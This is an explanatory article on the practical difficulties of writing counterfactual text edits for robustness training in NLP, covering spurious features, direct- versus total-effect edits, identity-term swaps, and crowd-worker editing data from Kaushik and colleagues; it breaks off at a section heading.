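# Practical difficulties of writing counterfactual text examples for robustness training in NLP

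## What counterfactual text examples are and why they are written

A counterfactual text example is a text rewritten to show what the original would have been if one chosen factor had been different. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) add such examples to a model's training data, a practice known as counterfactual data augmentation. They do this to make the model robust, meaning that it stays accurate on texts from sources other than its training data.

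A classifier might read film reviews and decide whether each verdict is positive or negative. The correct answer is the label. An invented review and two edits of it are shown below.

| Version | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Seed example | A dull horror film with a plot that goes nowhere. | Negative |
| Label-flipping edit | A gripping horror film with a plot that races along. | Positive |
| Label-preserving edit | A dull romantic film with a plot that goes nowhere. | Negative |

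The seed example is the original text that the editor changes. The label-flipping edit reverses the verdict and keeps the genre, while the label-preserving edit changes the genre and keeps the label. "Dull" is a robust feature because its relation to the label stays the same when the reviews come from a different source. "Horror" is a spurious feature because it may predict the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere.

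The genre example has a basis in real data. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained simple linear classifiers on IMDb film reviews and found that "horror" was strong evidence of a negative verdict and "romantic" was strong evidence of a positive one. When they trained on both the original reviews and versions in which crowd workers had reversed the verdict, the two words stopped predicting sentiment.

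Suppose 100 reviews mention horror and 80 of them are negative. Editors write a copy of each review that reverses the verdict but keeps the word "horror", which adds 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones. The word now appears in 100 reviews of each kind, so it no longer helps predict the verdict. Swapping genres also works. If the data also include 100 romance reviews, 80 of them positive, editors can add copies of all 200 reviews with the genres exchanged and the verdicts kept. Each genre then has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. Both calculations assume that the editors changed only what they meant to change.

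### How a spurious correlation arises

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research combining causal inference and NLP, traces spurious correlations to two conditions. First, some factor Z carries information about both the text X and the label Y in the training data. Second, the relationship between Z and Y in that data is not guaranteed to hold elsewhere. A model that learns to predict Y will use the parts of X that reveal Z, and it will make errors when the relationship between Z and Y changes.

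They illustrate this with a medical research centre that wants a classifier to detect a condition from patient records. The records come from several hospitals, which differ in how often they see the condition and in how their staff write. A hospital that specialises in the condition may open every record with the same boilerplate. The classifier can then learn to treat the boilerplate as a sign of disease, although it cannot distinguish between patients within that hospital. Accuracy falls at a new hospital, whose records are out-of-distribution data, meaning test data from a different source or population than the training data.

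A feature's weight can differ between sources even when the feature is not spurious. As the survey notes, the word "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, but it is directly relevant to the verdict in both cases.

Statistics alone cannot show which features are spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a set of reviews whose writers like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise, but only changing "amazing" is likely to reverse the sentiment. Conversely, if unhappy reviewers write "wasn't delicious" as often as happy ones write "was delicious", the word "delicious" does not predict sentiment by itself, although replacing it still reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that calling a feature spurious always requires knowledge of the task. Every counterfactual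 edit therefore depends on a prior judgement about the subject matter.

Much of the research concerns natural language inference (NLI), where this judgement is harder than it is for film genres. An NLI model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). In one example from Kaushik and colleagues' data, the premise describes an older man with glasses who raises his eyebrows. This entails "The man wears glasses", contradicts "The man has no glasses" and is neutral towards "The man wears bifocals". The crowd workers who wrote the large NLI datasets often negated the premise to write a contradiction, so negation words came to predict the contradiction label.

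A correlation in a dataset does not prove that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, report that in MNLI, a large NLI dataset, the odds of a contradiction label are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears as when it doesn't. To test whether trained classifiers depend on such patterns, they had a language model remove each pattern while keeping the relation between the two sentences, and measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. Of ten suspected patterns, nine passed this check for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two small language models from 2018 and 2019. For sentiment, they found no pattern that the classifiers used. The horror film example therefore illustrates the problem clearly but is weak evidence that sentiment classifiers built on pretrained language models still have it.

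### Invariance, sensitivity and the edits that train for them

Feder and colleagues describe two tests that a robust model should pass. An invariance test changes Z, which should not affect the label, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that alters the true label Y and checks that the prediction changes with it. Label-preserving edits train a model for invariance by showing it the same label under different values of Z. They also make it possible to penalize the model during training for giving different predictions on two versions of one text. Label-flipping edits train for sensitivity by showing the model texts that share their incidental features but differ in label.

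Recent models still fail invariance tests. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open model, whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They ran every summary twice, changing only one gender word in the prompt. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and most often for hypertension. The test relies on their judgement that gender is irrelevant to these diagnoses once the clinical evidence is known. The summary itself stayed the same, so any pronouns in it could contradict the new gender word. The models they tested had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for much larger ones.

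In early tests of sensitivity, simple classifiers did worse than pretrained ones. In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on about 1,700 original reviews. It scored 80% on other original reviews but 51%, no better than guessing, on reviews with the verdict reversed. BERT's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

Invariance is the wrong demand for some features that researchers call spurious. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, sort features by two probabilities:

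- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else that fits the context replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the feature into a text that lacks it, and that has a different label, would produce the label in question.

A director's name in a film review is low on both necessity and sufficiency, and a model should ignore it. Negation in NLI is high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Removing "not" from a contradiction will often change the label, but many sentences with "not" don't contradict anything. A model that ignored negation would be bad at the task, so the test should look for reliance on negation alone. That requires changing the words around the negation, which brings new features into the test.

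Joshi and colleagues found this problem with word overlap, another feature that is necessary but insufficient. They tested RoBERTa-large on pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it. The model got 93.6% right on such pairs from MNLI and 56.2% on pairs from HANS, a purpose-built test set. They point out that HANS also requires understanding constructions such as the passive, which are rare in MNLI. The lower score therefore reflects both reliance on overlap and unfamiliar grammar.

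### Why someone has to write the missing text

Each record was written by a physician at one hospital, and nobody will see the note that the same patient would have received at another. The survey connects this gap to what the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference, that we cannot observe the same unit both with and without a treatment. Text has an advantage over medicine here because, once somebody has written the other version, a researcher can run the classifier on both and see both predictions.

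Researchers can also give extra weight to the rare texts in their existing data that break the pattern. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, accept that with unlimited data this would lead to the same classifier as adding counterfactual examples. But it can require a much larger sample, especially when the spurious factor and the label nearly always occur together. Rare diseases and privacy rules make larger samples of clinical notes hard to get.

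The same researchers tested the hospital example, with individual caregivers as Z. They trained a classifier on notes from MIMIC-III, a medical dataset, and added estimates of the discharge summaries that other caregivers would have written for the same patients. On notes from outside hospitals, precision (the share of the conditions it reported that were correct) rose by more than 7 percentage points and recall (the share of actual conditions that it found) by more than 8. These counterfactuals were numerical representations, not readable notes. The researchers made them by taking a patient's earlier note and adding the difference that another caregiver had made for a similar patient. The gain therefore supports the idea of counterfactual augmentation more than any method of rewriting.

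They did use rewritten text in a smaller test on restaurant reviews, where they selected the data so that mentions of food correlated with the rating. Accuracy rose from 64% to 75% when a language model rewrote reviews with matched examples as a guide. Asking a language model for more examples without that guidance lowered accuracy to 62%.

There are three ways to write counterfactuals. In manual editing, people revise the text themselves, which is relatively expensive but usually gives fluent and accurate results. Keyword replacement swaps words from a fixed list, such as "he" for "she", and works best when the factor being changed is expressed in a few predictable words. Automated rewriting uses a language model for the whole revision, in the hope that the result will be as fluent as a person's but cost less.

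### Changing the true label and changing a model's prediction

The word "counterfactual" has a second use in NLP. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines a counterfactual example as the smallest edit c of a text x for which a given model f returns a chosen different prediction, f(c) = y′, regardless of the true label. These edits were originally used to explain a model's decision by showing which words it depended on.

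Suppose a flawed classifier classifies the dull horror film as negative and the dull romantic film as positive. The genre edit works as an explanation because it exposes the classifier's reliance on genre. But storing the edited review as a positive training example would teach the next model the same error that augmentation should remove. The edited review is still negative, and when labeled that way, it is a useful label-preserving example.

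In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also distinguish flipping a model's prediction for explanation from flipping the ground-truth label for augmentation, and they show how easily the two are confused in practice. The usual measure of success for label-flipping edits is the label flip rate, the share of edited texts whose label differs from that of the original. Researchers often use another model to assign the new label, and so count a change in that model's prediction as a change in the true label.

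They compared 15 judge models with the answers of 90 native English speakers, and even the best judge differed from the human results by 22.78% on average. The human answers are also an imperfect standard, because agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, the gap between judges and humans is large enough to cast doubt on any flip rate measured only by a judge model.

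### Three difficulties

Feder and colleagues give three reasons why good counterfactual texts are hard to produce. One is that the writer must change a single attribute and hold everything else constant. Their example is turning a book review into a restaurant review while leaving "everything else" unchanged. Even a fluent writer would struggle to say what should remain once the plot and characters are gone.

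Smaller edits can fail in the same way. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) gives an example in which a language model, prompted to change only the physician's writing style in a clinical note, left out critical medical information and invented other content. The example was chosen to introduce a competing method, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. But a note that has lost its clinical evidence may no longer support the diagnosis it is labeled with.

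Imprecise instructions are a separate problem, which a skilled editor cannot solve alone. An instruction to turn American English into British English, for instance, settles the spelling of "colors" but not whether "Congress" should become "Parliament". If editors decide such cases by intuition, it is hard to know what kind of robustness training on the data can provide.

Edits can also introduce new spurious correlations. Editors who must rewrite NLI examples without negation may all choose the same alternative wording, which then predicts the label just as negation did. An incomplete word list, such as one that swaps pronouns but not first names, can leave mismatches that appear mainly in edited texts. Automated rewriters seldom use an explicit causal model of the text, so they can fail to remove the old correlation and add a new one in the same edit.

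## Deciding what an edit should change

An editor who turns American English into British English must decide whether to replace "Congress" with "Parliament". Feder and colleagues point out that this depends on whether the author's location affects the meaning of the text. If it does, a British author would have written about something different, and the edit should reflect that.

### Direct-effect and total-effect edits

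A small causal model helps to separate the two options. Let Z be the author's locale and M the meaning that the author wants to express. The meaning depends on the locale and on U, which stands for everything else that shapes the author's intentions:

M = m(Z, U)

The text X depends on the locale, the meaning and V, which covers remaining influences such as a taste for short sentences:

X = g(Z, M, V)

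The locale therefore affects spelling and vocabulary directly, and it affects the content of the text through the meaning. An editor who changes the locale from z (the U.S.) to z′ (the U.K.) can make either of two edits:

- The direct-effect edit is g(z′, m(z, U), V). The editor adopts British wording but keeps the meaning that the American author had in mind.
- The total-effect edit is g(z′, m(z′, U), V). The editor adopts British wording and also changes the meaning to what the same author would have wanted to express in the U.K.

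An invented sentence shows the difference.

| Version | Text | Sentiment | Which country's legislature is this about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed example | Congress chose hideous colors for its new website. | Negative | U.S. |
| Direct-effect edit | Congress chose hideous colours for its new website. | Negative | U.S. |
| Total-effect edit | Parliament chose hideous colours for its new website. | Negative | U.K. |

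Both edits preserve the label for a sentiment classifier. For a classifier that identifies the country, the total-effect edit changes the correct label, so an editor who copied the old label would create a mislabeled training example. The same sentence labeled "U.K." would be a valid label-flipping edit.

Even for sentiment, the two edits train for different kinds of robustness. Suppose the American texts in a dataset are mostly complaints about Congress, while the British texts are more positive about Parliament. Direct-effect edits add complaints about Congress in British spelling, so "Congress" still predicts a negative label. Total-effect edits add complaints about Parliament and praise for Congress, which weakens that correlation as well.

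But total-effect edits require more guesswork. The table assumes that U includes a wish to complain about one's own national legislature. An author particularly interested in American politics would have written about Congress even from London, and the total-effect edit would then keep the word. An editor can't tell from the seed example which kind of author wrote it. Some references, such as one to the Electoral College, also have no obvious British counterpart.

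The same choice arises in research on discrimination. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) discusses admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. After adjustment for department, their rate was slightly higher than men's. Changing the gender on an application while keeping the department would show the direct effect of gender, and letting the department change too would show the total effect. The paper calls department choice a "resolving variable" if analysts accept its influence as non-discriminatory.

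They also prove that statistical patterns alone cannot, in general, show whether gender influences a prediction through a route the analyst doesn't accept, because two different causal structures can produce identical data. By the same reasoning, collecting more American and British texts wouldn't necessarily settle what to do with "Congress". Whoever writes the edit specification has to decide which consequences of locale should change with it.

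### Two ways to reverse a verdict

Label-flipping edits need a similar decision. In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues asked crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, the review stayed coherent and nothing changed unnecessarily. The workers replaced adjectives, and in one review they raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. They added sarcasm by putting quotation marks around words such as "deep" and "realistic", and recast reported facts as hopes, so that a fantastic underground world became one that was "supposed to be fantastic".

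The choice of edit affects what a classifier can learn. When an editor turns a positive review negative, replacing "realistic" with "unconvincing" leaves "realistic" as evidence of praise. If the editor instead keeps "realistic" and puts it in sarcastic quotation marks, the word now appears in a negative review. A classifier that only counts words will then treat it as weaker evidence of praise, even though it still indicates praise when used sincerely.

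Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe two causal readings of the task, which amount to different instructions:

- **Text causes label.** A reader decides on the label after reading the text. The editor should make the smallest change that would lead a reader to call the review positive.
- **Label causes text.** The author's opinion shaped the review. The editor should imagine that the author had liked the film and write the review that would have resulted, with all other influences unchanged.

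The following invented review shows how far apart the results can be.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Seed example | A dreadful thriller. The killer is obvious from the first scene, and I walked out after an hour. 2/10. |
| Only the adjective and rating changed | A superb thriller. The killer is obvious from the first scene, and I walked out after an hour. 9/10. |
| Smallest coherent edit for a reader | A superb thriller. The killer is impossible to guess, and I stayed to the end. 9/10. |
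| What the author might have written | A superb thriller. The killer is obvious from the first scene, which makes every conversation tense, and I stayed for the credits. 9/10. |

In the last version, the reviewer's opinion has changed but the film hasn't. The edit keeps the obvious killer, which may have helped cause the bad opinion, and changes the walking out, which was a result of it. An editor who only wants to convince a reader that the review is positive could also make the killer hard to guess, but the edited text would then describe a different film.

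The appropriate reading depends partly on where the labels come from. Feder and colleagues note that in content moderation the label is an effect of the text, because a moderator reads a comment and then judges it. In their hospital example, the physician's diagnosis comes first and influences the note. Film reviews can fit either reading. If the label is the reviewer's star rating, the reviewer's opinion affected both the rating and the text, but if annotators labeled the reviews afterwards, the text determined the label.

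Asking editors to avoid unnecessary changes fits the text-causes-label reading better. Someone who had liked the film might have written a review of a different length or discussed other scenes, rather than changing as few words of a negative review as possible. If satisfied reviewers tend to write shorter reviews, then under the label-causes-text reading the editor should shorten the text, but a minimal edit leaves its length unchanged. Training on minimal edits would teach a classifier to ignore length, even though the reviewer's opinion affects it.

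Minimal edits are easier to check, however. Kaushik and colleagues inspected the revised reviews and rejected those whose sentiment had not changed, which any careful reader can judge. If a project instead treats the label as a cause of the text, its editors have to guess what the original author would have written had the review been positive. Nobody can check that guess, and two editors can reasonably guess differently.

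### When minimal edits and coherence conflict

If an editor changes only the adjective and the rating in the invented review, the reviewer calls the film superb but still walks out of it. The label is arguably positive, but the text isn't coherent. The editor must also change the walkout, even though a reader who saw only the first sentence and the rating would already call the review positive. Whether that extra change is unnecessary depends on whether the edit only has to flip the label or also has to keep the text coherent.

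An editor who only needs to change the label can keep the walkout, but one who needs to produce a believable positive review has to remove it and perhaps other details too. A long review might mention yawning neighbours, a wasted evening and a warning to friends. Each one the editor changes makes the review more coherent but the edit less minimal. The crowd workers had three instructions but no rule for which requirement takes priority.

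An edited NLI example can be grammatical and correctly labeled but still implausible. In one of Kaushik and colleagues' examples, the premise describes an exhausted woman riding her bicycle in a competition, and the hypothesis mentions a tall person on a bike. The label is neutral because the premise doesn't give the woman's height. A worker changed it to entailment by making the event a competition "for people above 7 ft". The edit is short and produces the intended label, but few people would describe a real scene that way.

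NLI has one advantage because the task can define part of what stays fixed. Workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis and left the other sentence intact. But the same questions still apply to the sentence being edited. Kaushik and colleagues also observe that opinions matter more than stated facts in sentiment analysis, while the opposite holds for NLI. An instruction to "keep the facts and change the opinions" might therefore work for film reviews but be useless for NLI, where the edit is usually meant to change the facts.

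### Identity edits that change the meaning

Researchers often swap words for gender, religion, race or sexual orientation to train a model to treat groups alike. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of a classifier that judged "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2% likely. The sentences have the same correct label, so the swap exposes an error. To measure such errors, they exchanged terms from a list of 50 and required that the classifier's scores for the original x and the edited text x′ differ by no more than a chosen tolerance ε:

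|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Other swaps change the correct label. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, while "That's so straight" isn't. Replacing "black" with "white" in "black power" can turn a nontoxic comment into a toxic one. Garg and colleagues call these pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal predictions for them can harm the more vulnerable group, because the classifier may stop detecting attacks on that group.

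They looked for this harm in a classifier trained with a strong penalty for scoring the two versions differently. Among toxic comments that contained identity terms, it got 83 wrong that a classifier without the penalty got right. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. None of 20 comments that only the penalized classifier got right had one. Inappropriate swaps therefore seem to have caused a substantial share of the new errors, though the numbers are small and depend on one person's judgement.

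One possible solution is to swap terms only in nontoxic comments. Garg and colleagues reasoned that a toxic comment may be toxic because it targets a particular group, whereas a harmless comment usually stays harmless when the group is changed. But when they applied the penalty only to nontoxic comments, the average difference between scores on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The classifier had learned similar internal representations for the identity terms, which affected every comment containing them. These were small convolutional networks from 2018, and larger models may separate the contexts better. Still, the result shows that training on suitable seed examples can also change how a model treats dissimilar texts.

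Some identity swaps also affect which other words fit in the sentence. Garg and colleagues mention "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". Changing only the first word gives "Jews go to church", a direct-effect edit that keeps the place of worship fixed. Changing both words is a total-effect edit, which lets the place follow the religion. Either may suit training a toxicity classifier, but only the second is likely to preserve the label if the task is to check whether a statement is true.

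### Grammar and names

Grammar can require further changes even when the editor wants to alter only one noun. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod et al., 2019) uses the Spanish sentence "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled). Making the engineer a woman while keeping the sentence grammatical requires changing four of the six words, which gives "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta".

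Their method makes the trade-off between grammar and minimality explicit. The program assigns each word grammatical tags, changes the noun's gender and then searches for the most probable tags for the remaining words. The probability of a set of tags is proportional to a product of two kinds of factors. One is larger when grammatically connected words agree. The other equals α, a number greater than 1, when a word keeps its original tags, and 1 when it doesn't. A higher α therefore favours smaller edits. If α is too high, only the noun changes, and the program produces the ungrammatical "El ingeniera alemán es muy experto".

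On Spanish test sentences, about 93% of the gender changes made by one version of the program were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the changes it should have made. It had trouble with phrases such as "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer) because it failed to link both nouns to the same man. Agreement rules alone would also allow a female engineer and a male writer, so an editor has to know whether the nouns refer to the same person.

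English needs fewer agreement changes, but names create a similar problem. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay et al., 2019) describes an earlier method that left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person. This prevented "Elizabeth ... she ... queen" from becoming "Elizabeth ... he ... king". But in a text about Tom that says "He is a successful and powerful executive", the method also left "he" unchanged. Because the method added an edited copy of the whole text to the training data, the association between "he" and "executive" appeared twice, which strengthened the stereotype the edit was meant to reduce.

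Hall Maudslay and colleagues' solution was to change the name as well. They used U.S. records to match 2,500 male first names with 2,500 female ones, looking for pairs that were similarly common and similarly strongly associated with one gender. Without this matching, replacing "John" with "Taylor" might not change the apparent gender, and replacing the common name "James" with the rare "Sybil" could make "Sybil" a new sign of contexts that mostly concern men.

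In tests on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, the method made words with strong gender associations cluster less by gender. A standard measure of this clustering fell by 49% on average, and none of the other methods compared reduced this kind of indirect bias. The result is for 2019-era embeddings, but the problem of mismatched names applies to any swap. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) also notes that leaving names unchanged can produce semantically incorrect sentences.

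Changing names has side effects. Names matched by frequency and gender may still suggest different ages or ethnic backgrounds. In text about real people, a new name can also make a true statement false. That may not matter for sentiment classification, but it would for a system that answers factual questions.

### Whether race or gender can change alone

A deeper objection is to the causal model's assumption that U and V can stay the same while Z changes. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, review arguments that this makes no sense for race, because race shapes so much of a person's life that two people cannot be identical except for their race. They cite the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who criticizes attempts to isolate the effect of race for relying on a "sociologically incoherent conception of what race references".

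An editor must decide how much of the original text to keep. Suppose a patient's record mentions their neighbourhood, work and previous medical care. Race may have influenced all of these through segregation and discrimination. A total-effect edit would have to invent another life history, and the editor would have no clear basis for saying it belonged to the same patient. A direct-effect edit could change one word, but calling this a change of race would treat all the other consequences of race as separate from it.

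Hanna and colleagues also argue that race isn't a single variable. A person's racial identity can differ from the category they choose on a form or the race that others perceive. Perceived race is relevant to discrimination by a reader, who may infer it from a surname or dialect. Self-identified race is more relevant to questions about voting or social networks. An instruction to "change the author's race" doesn't specify which of these to change.

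Kilbertus and colleagues suggest changing an observable proxy for race or gender, such as a name. They accept that interventions on race and gender themselves are hard to define and that nobody can assign these properties at random in an experiment. A name is easier to change. Their criterion is that the distribution of predictions R should be the same whichever value someone gives to the proxy P:

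P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

Here "do" means setting the proxy to a value, rather than selecting people who already have that value. Garg and colleagues similarly defend their word swaps on the grounds that the swaps change identity terms in a text, not a person's identity.

This reply makes the edit possible but narrows what it can show. According to Hanna and colleagues, Kohler-Hausmann has criticized experiments that vary names because they cannot isolate the effect of race, although she accepts that they can sometimes support an ethical judgement about discrimination. A classifier that gives the same prediction after a name swap is robust to that swap, but it may still respond to a dialect, neighbourhood or school associated with race. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) adds that researchers variously define "proxy" by statistical dependence, causal effects or intentions,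 so the choice of a proxy needs its own justification.

Even a name can have direct and total effects. Suppose that referees write warmer letters about applicants with certain names. In the linear example that Kilbertus and colleagues use, a feature X (here, the warmth of the letter) depends on race A, the name P and other influences N:

X = α·A + β·P + N

A model then scores the applicant using the name and the letter:

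R = λ₁·P + λ₂·X

If an editor swaps only the name in the letter, the score changes by λ₁ for each unit of P. Training the model to ignore such swaps sets λ₁ to zero. But if the applicant had had the other name when the referee wrote the letter, the letter's warmth would also have changed, and the total effect would be λ₁ + λ₂β. Kilbertus and colleagues' criterion requires this sum to be zero. With λ₂ = 1 and β = 0.5, λ₁ would have to be −0.5, so the model would use the name to correct for the referee's bias.

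Swapping only the name therefore cannot guarantee that the name has no influence on the final score. To test the total effect, an editor would have to rewrite the letter as the referee would have written it about someone with the other name. The editor would again have to guess at an unobserved text, but this question is much narrower than how a person's whole life would have differed.

### What an edit specification should include

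A complete edit specification needs to state which factor to change, which of its consequences should change with it, what should stay fixed, and how to label the edited text. The table gives specifications for three edits, with choices suited to the stated tasks.

| Part of the specification | U.S. to U.K. English, for sentiment | Negative to positive film review | Name swap, for rating recommendation letters |
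|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | The variety of English | The author's opinion of the film | The applicant's first name |
| Consequences that follow | Spelling and vocabulary | Evaluations, star rating and actions caused by the opinion | Every mention of the name; pronouns if the new name suggests a different gender |
| What stays fixed | Institutions, events and opinions | The film, its genre and the events in its plot | Qualifications, experience and the referee's assessment |
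| How to assign the label | Copy the label from the seed example | Ask readers to judge the edited review without seeing its intended label | Copy the label if it reflects only the stated qualifications and assessment |

The film specification uses the label-causes-text reading but still has readers check the result. Readers can catch a failed edit, but their agreement doesn't prove that the author would have written the new version. For minimal edits under the text-causes-label reading, the second row would be much shorter, listing only the changes needed to alter the reader's judgement and keep the review coherent.

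The specification also needs to rank its requirements. For instance, an editor could first make the new label clear, then restore coherence, and only then look for changes to undo. Without a ranking, one editor could keep the walkout and another could remove it, and both could claim to have followed the instructions.

Some seed examples have no suitable edit, and editors should be able to skip them. Changing "gay" to "straight" in "That's so gay" does not preserve the label for a toxicity classifier, and a sentence about the Electoral College may have no natural British counterpart. Skipping such texts makes the added data cover some kinds of text better than others, so the people training the model need to know which seed examples the editors skipped and why.

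## How human editors carry out the edits

Crowd workers' instructions are usually much shorter than the specifications above. Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers only three requirements: the edited text had to fit the new label, stay coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. Their records of the work show what editors do with such instructions.

### Collecting the edits

The editors came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers had to live in the U.S. and have completed at least 500 tasks, with an approval rate above 97%. After pilot tests to set the pay and improve the instructions, 713 people took part, and the final data include edits by 518 of them.

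For sentiment analysis, the researchers left out the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews to keep the task manageable. They drew 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative, and gave each review to two workers to revise. Over four weeks they read every revision and rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment hadn't changed or because the text was spam. They approved no revision for 60 reviews, and kept one revision, chosen at random, for each of the other 2,440.

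The NLI work began with 2,500 premise-hypothesis pairs. For each pair, workers rewrote the hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels, and then did the same with the premise. Three other workers judged the label of every edited pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They kept an original pair only if all four of its edits were valid, and discarded about 9% of the data as a result. This rule probably removed the pairs that were hardest to edit, so the final data may make editing look easier than it is.

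In the pilot tests, workers spent about five minutes on a review and four on an NLI sentence. They earned $0.65 per revision, or $7.80 an hour for reviews, slightly above the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Each label check paid $0.15. Payments totaled $10,778.14, not counting the researchers' time.

### Agreement on where to edit

Because two workers revised each review, Kaushik and colleagues could measure how far they agreed on which parts to change. They used Jaccard overlap, the number of positions that both editors changed divided by the number that at least one of them changed. If A and B are the two sets of positions, then:

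J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

An invented sentence gives a small case.

| Version | Text | Positions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Seed example | I expected a clever thriller but got two hours of tedium. | None |
| Editor A | I expected a clever thriller and got two hours of suspense. | 6, 11 |
| Editor B | I expected a dull thriller but got two hours of delight. | 4, 11 |

Both editors changed the 11th word, and between them they changed three words, so the overlap is 1/3, or 33%. Their different replacements for "tedium" do not affect this measure.

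The workers' edits overlapped by 25.5% on average. The overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and fell steadily with length, to 16.2% for reviews of more than 300 tokens. Agreement was still probably better than chance, since two editors who each changed a random fifth of the words would overlap by only about 11%.

One explanation is that a review can be edited in many valid ways. Editors A and B each changed two words, and both produced a coherent positive sentence. Longer reviews can be edited in even more ways.

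The other explanation is that workers had no rule for balancing coherence against keeping edits small. Some may have changed only the main verdict, while others also changed the details that supported it. If all had aimed for full coherence, their edits should have overlapped more on long reviews, which often repeat the verdict in several places.

The overlap figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could show each worker the other's revision and ask whether it contained unnecessary changes or left something inconsistent. If workers accepted each other's versions, the disagreement would reflect harmless variety. Researchers could also tighten the instructions and see whether the overlap rose.

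As with "realistic" in the earlier example, the choice of words affects training even when both edits are valid. Editor A leaves "clever" in a positive sentence, so it now appears once with each label, while Editor B removes it. Adding both edits would have given a classifier more balanced data than adding B's alone. The researchers kept one revision of each review and so lost some of that variety.

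### What else the edits changed

Kaushik and colleagues found eight common kinds of edit in the film reviews. They didn't report how often workers used each kind, but their examples show that reversing the verdict usually changed something else as well.

| Kind of edit | Example | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a modifier | "Highly fascinating" becomes "highly expected" | The new phrase is unidiomatic |
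| Inserting a modifier | A landscape becomes a "predictable landscape" | The reviewer now criticizes something that the original only described |
| Suggesting sarcasm | Quotation marks go around "thriller-drama", and the worker adds "who are they kidding?" | The tone becomes mocking, and the film's genre is in doubt |
| Changing the rating | 3 stars become 8, and one of the "worst" scenes becomes one of the "wildest" | "Wildest" also describes what happens in the scene |
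| Recasting fact as hope | A world that "is fantastic" is now only "supposed to be fantastic" | A description of the film becomes a remark about its makers' intentions |
| Inserting a phrase | The film now gives no reason to watch "past 10 minutes" | The reviewer loses interest early but still calls the ending shocking |
| Weakening with a qualifier | "More and more intriguing" becomes "only slightly more intriguing" | The verb changes from present to past tense |

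Some of these side effects are hard to avoid, because a reviewer who dislikes a film will often sound different from one who likes it, and may well be sarcastic. But the change of tense has nothing to do with the verdict, and the quotation marks around "thriller-drama" cast doubt on the genre, which the edit should have left unchanged.

A single change of tense does little harm, but an off-target change that many workers make can become a new spurious feature.

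The quality checks could not have caught off-target changes. For film reviews, the researchers looked for spam and for edits that left the sentiment unchanged. For NLI, workers judged whether the new label was correct. Neither check covered whether the rest of the text had stayed the same, so the 2% rejection rate provides almost no information about such changes.

In the NLI edits, "no" was among the ten words that workers most often inserted when they rewrote a hypothesis to contradict its premise, but not when they aimed for entailment or a neutral label. The workers had therefore repeated the habit that made negation predict contradiction in the original data.

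The premise edits partly made up for this. Workers also kept each original hypothesis and rewrote its premise for the other two labels, so the same hypothesis appears once with every label and can't be used alone to predict the answer. When the researchers tested a classifier that saw only hypotheses, it got 60.2% of original pairs right after training on 8,300 original pairs, and 44.0% after training on the same number of original and edited pairs. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.7%, so the hypotheses still gave some clue to the label.

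A similar habit appears in edits of sexist posts. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) examines a collection in which crowd workers had made such posts non-sexist with as few changes as possible. The workers changed an average of 2.42 words or punctuation marks per post, and they often deleted the words for gender. For example, "Women are terrible drivers" could become "People are terrible drivers", which changes who the sentence is about as well as its label.

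The smallest edit can preserve a correlation that the added data should have removed. Suppose that 100 sexist posts all mention women, and that editors write a non-sexist version of each, deleting the mention in 60 of them. The mention then appears in 100 sexist posts and 40 non-sexist ones, so 71% of the posts that mention women are sexist. If editors had always kept the mention, the figure would be 50%, and mentioning women would not help predict whether a post is sexist.

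### What classifiers learned from the edits

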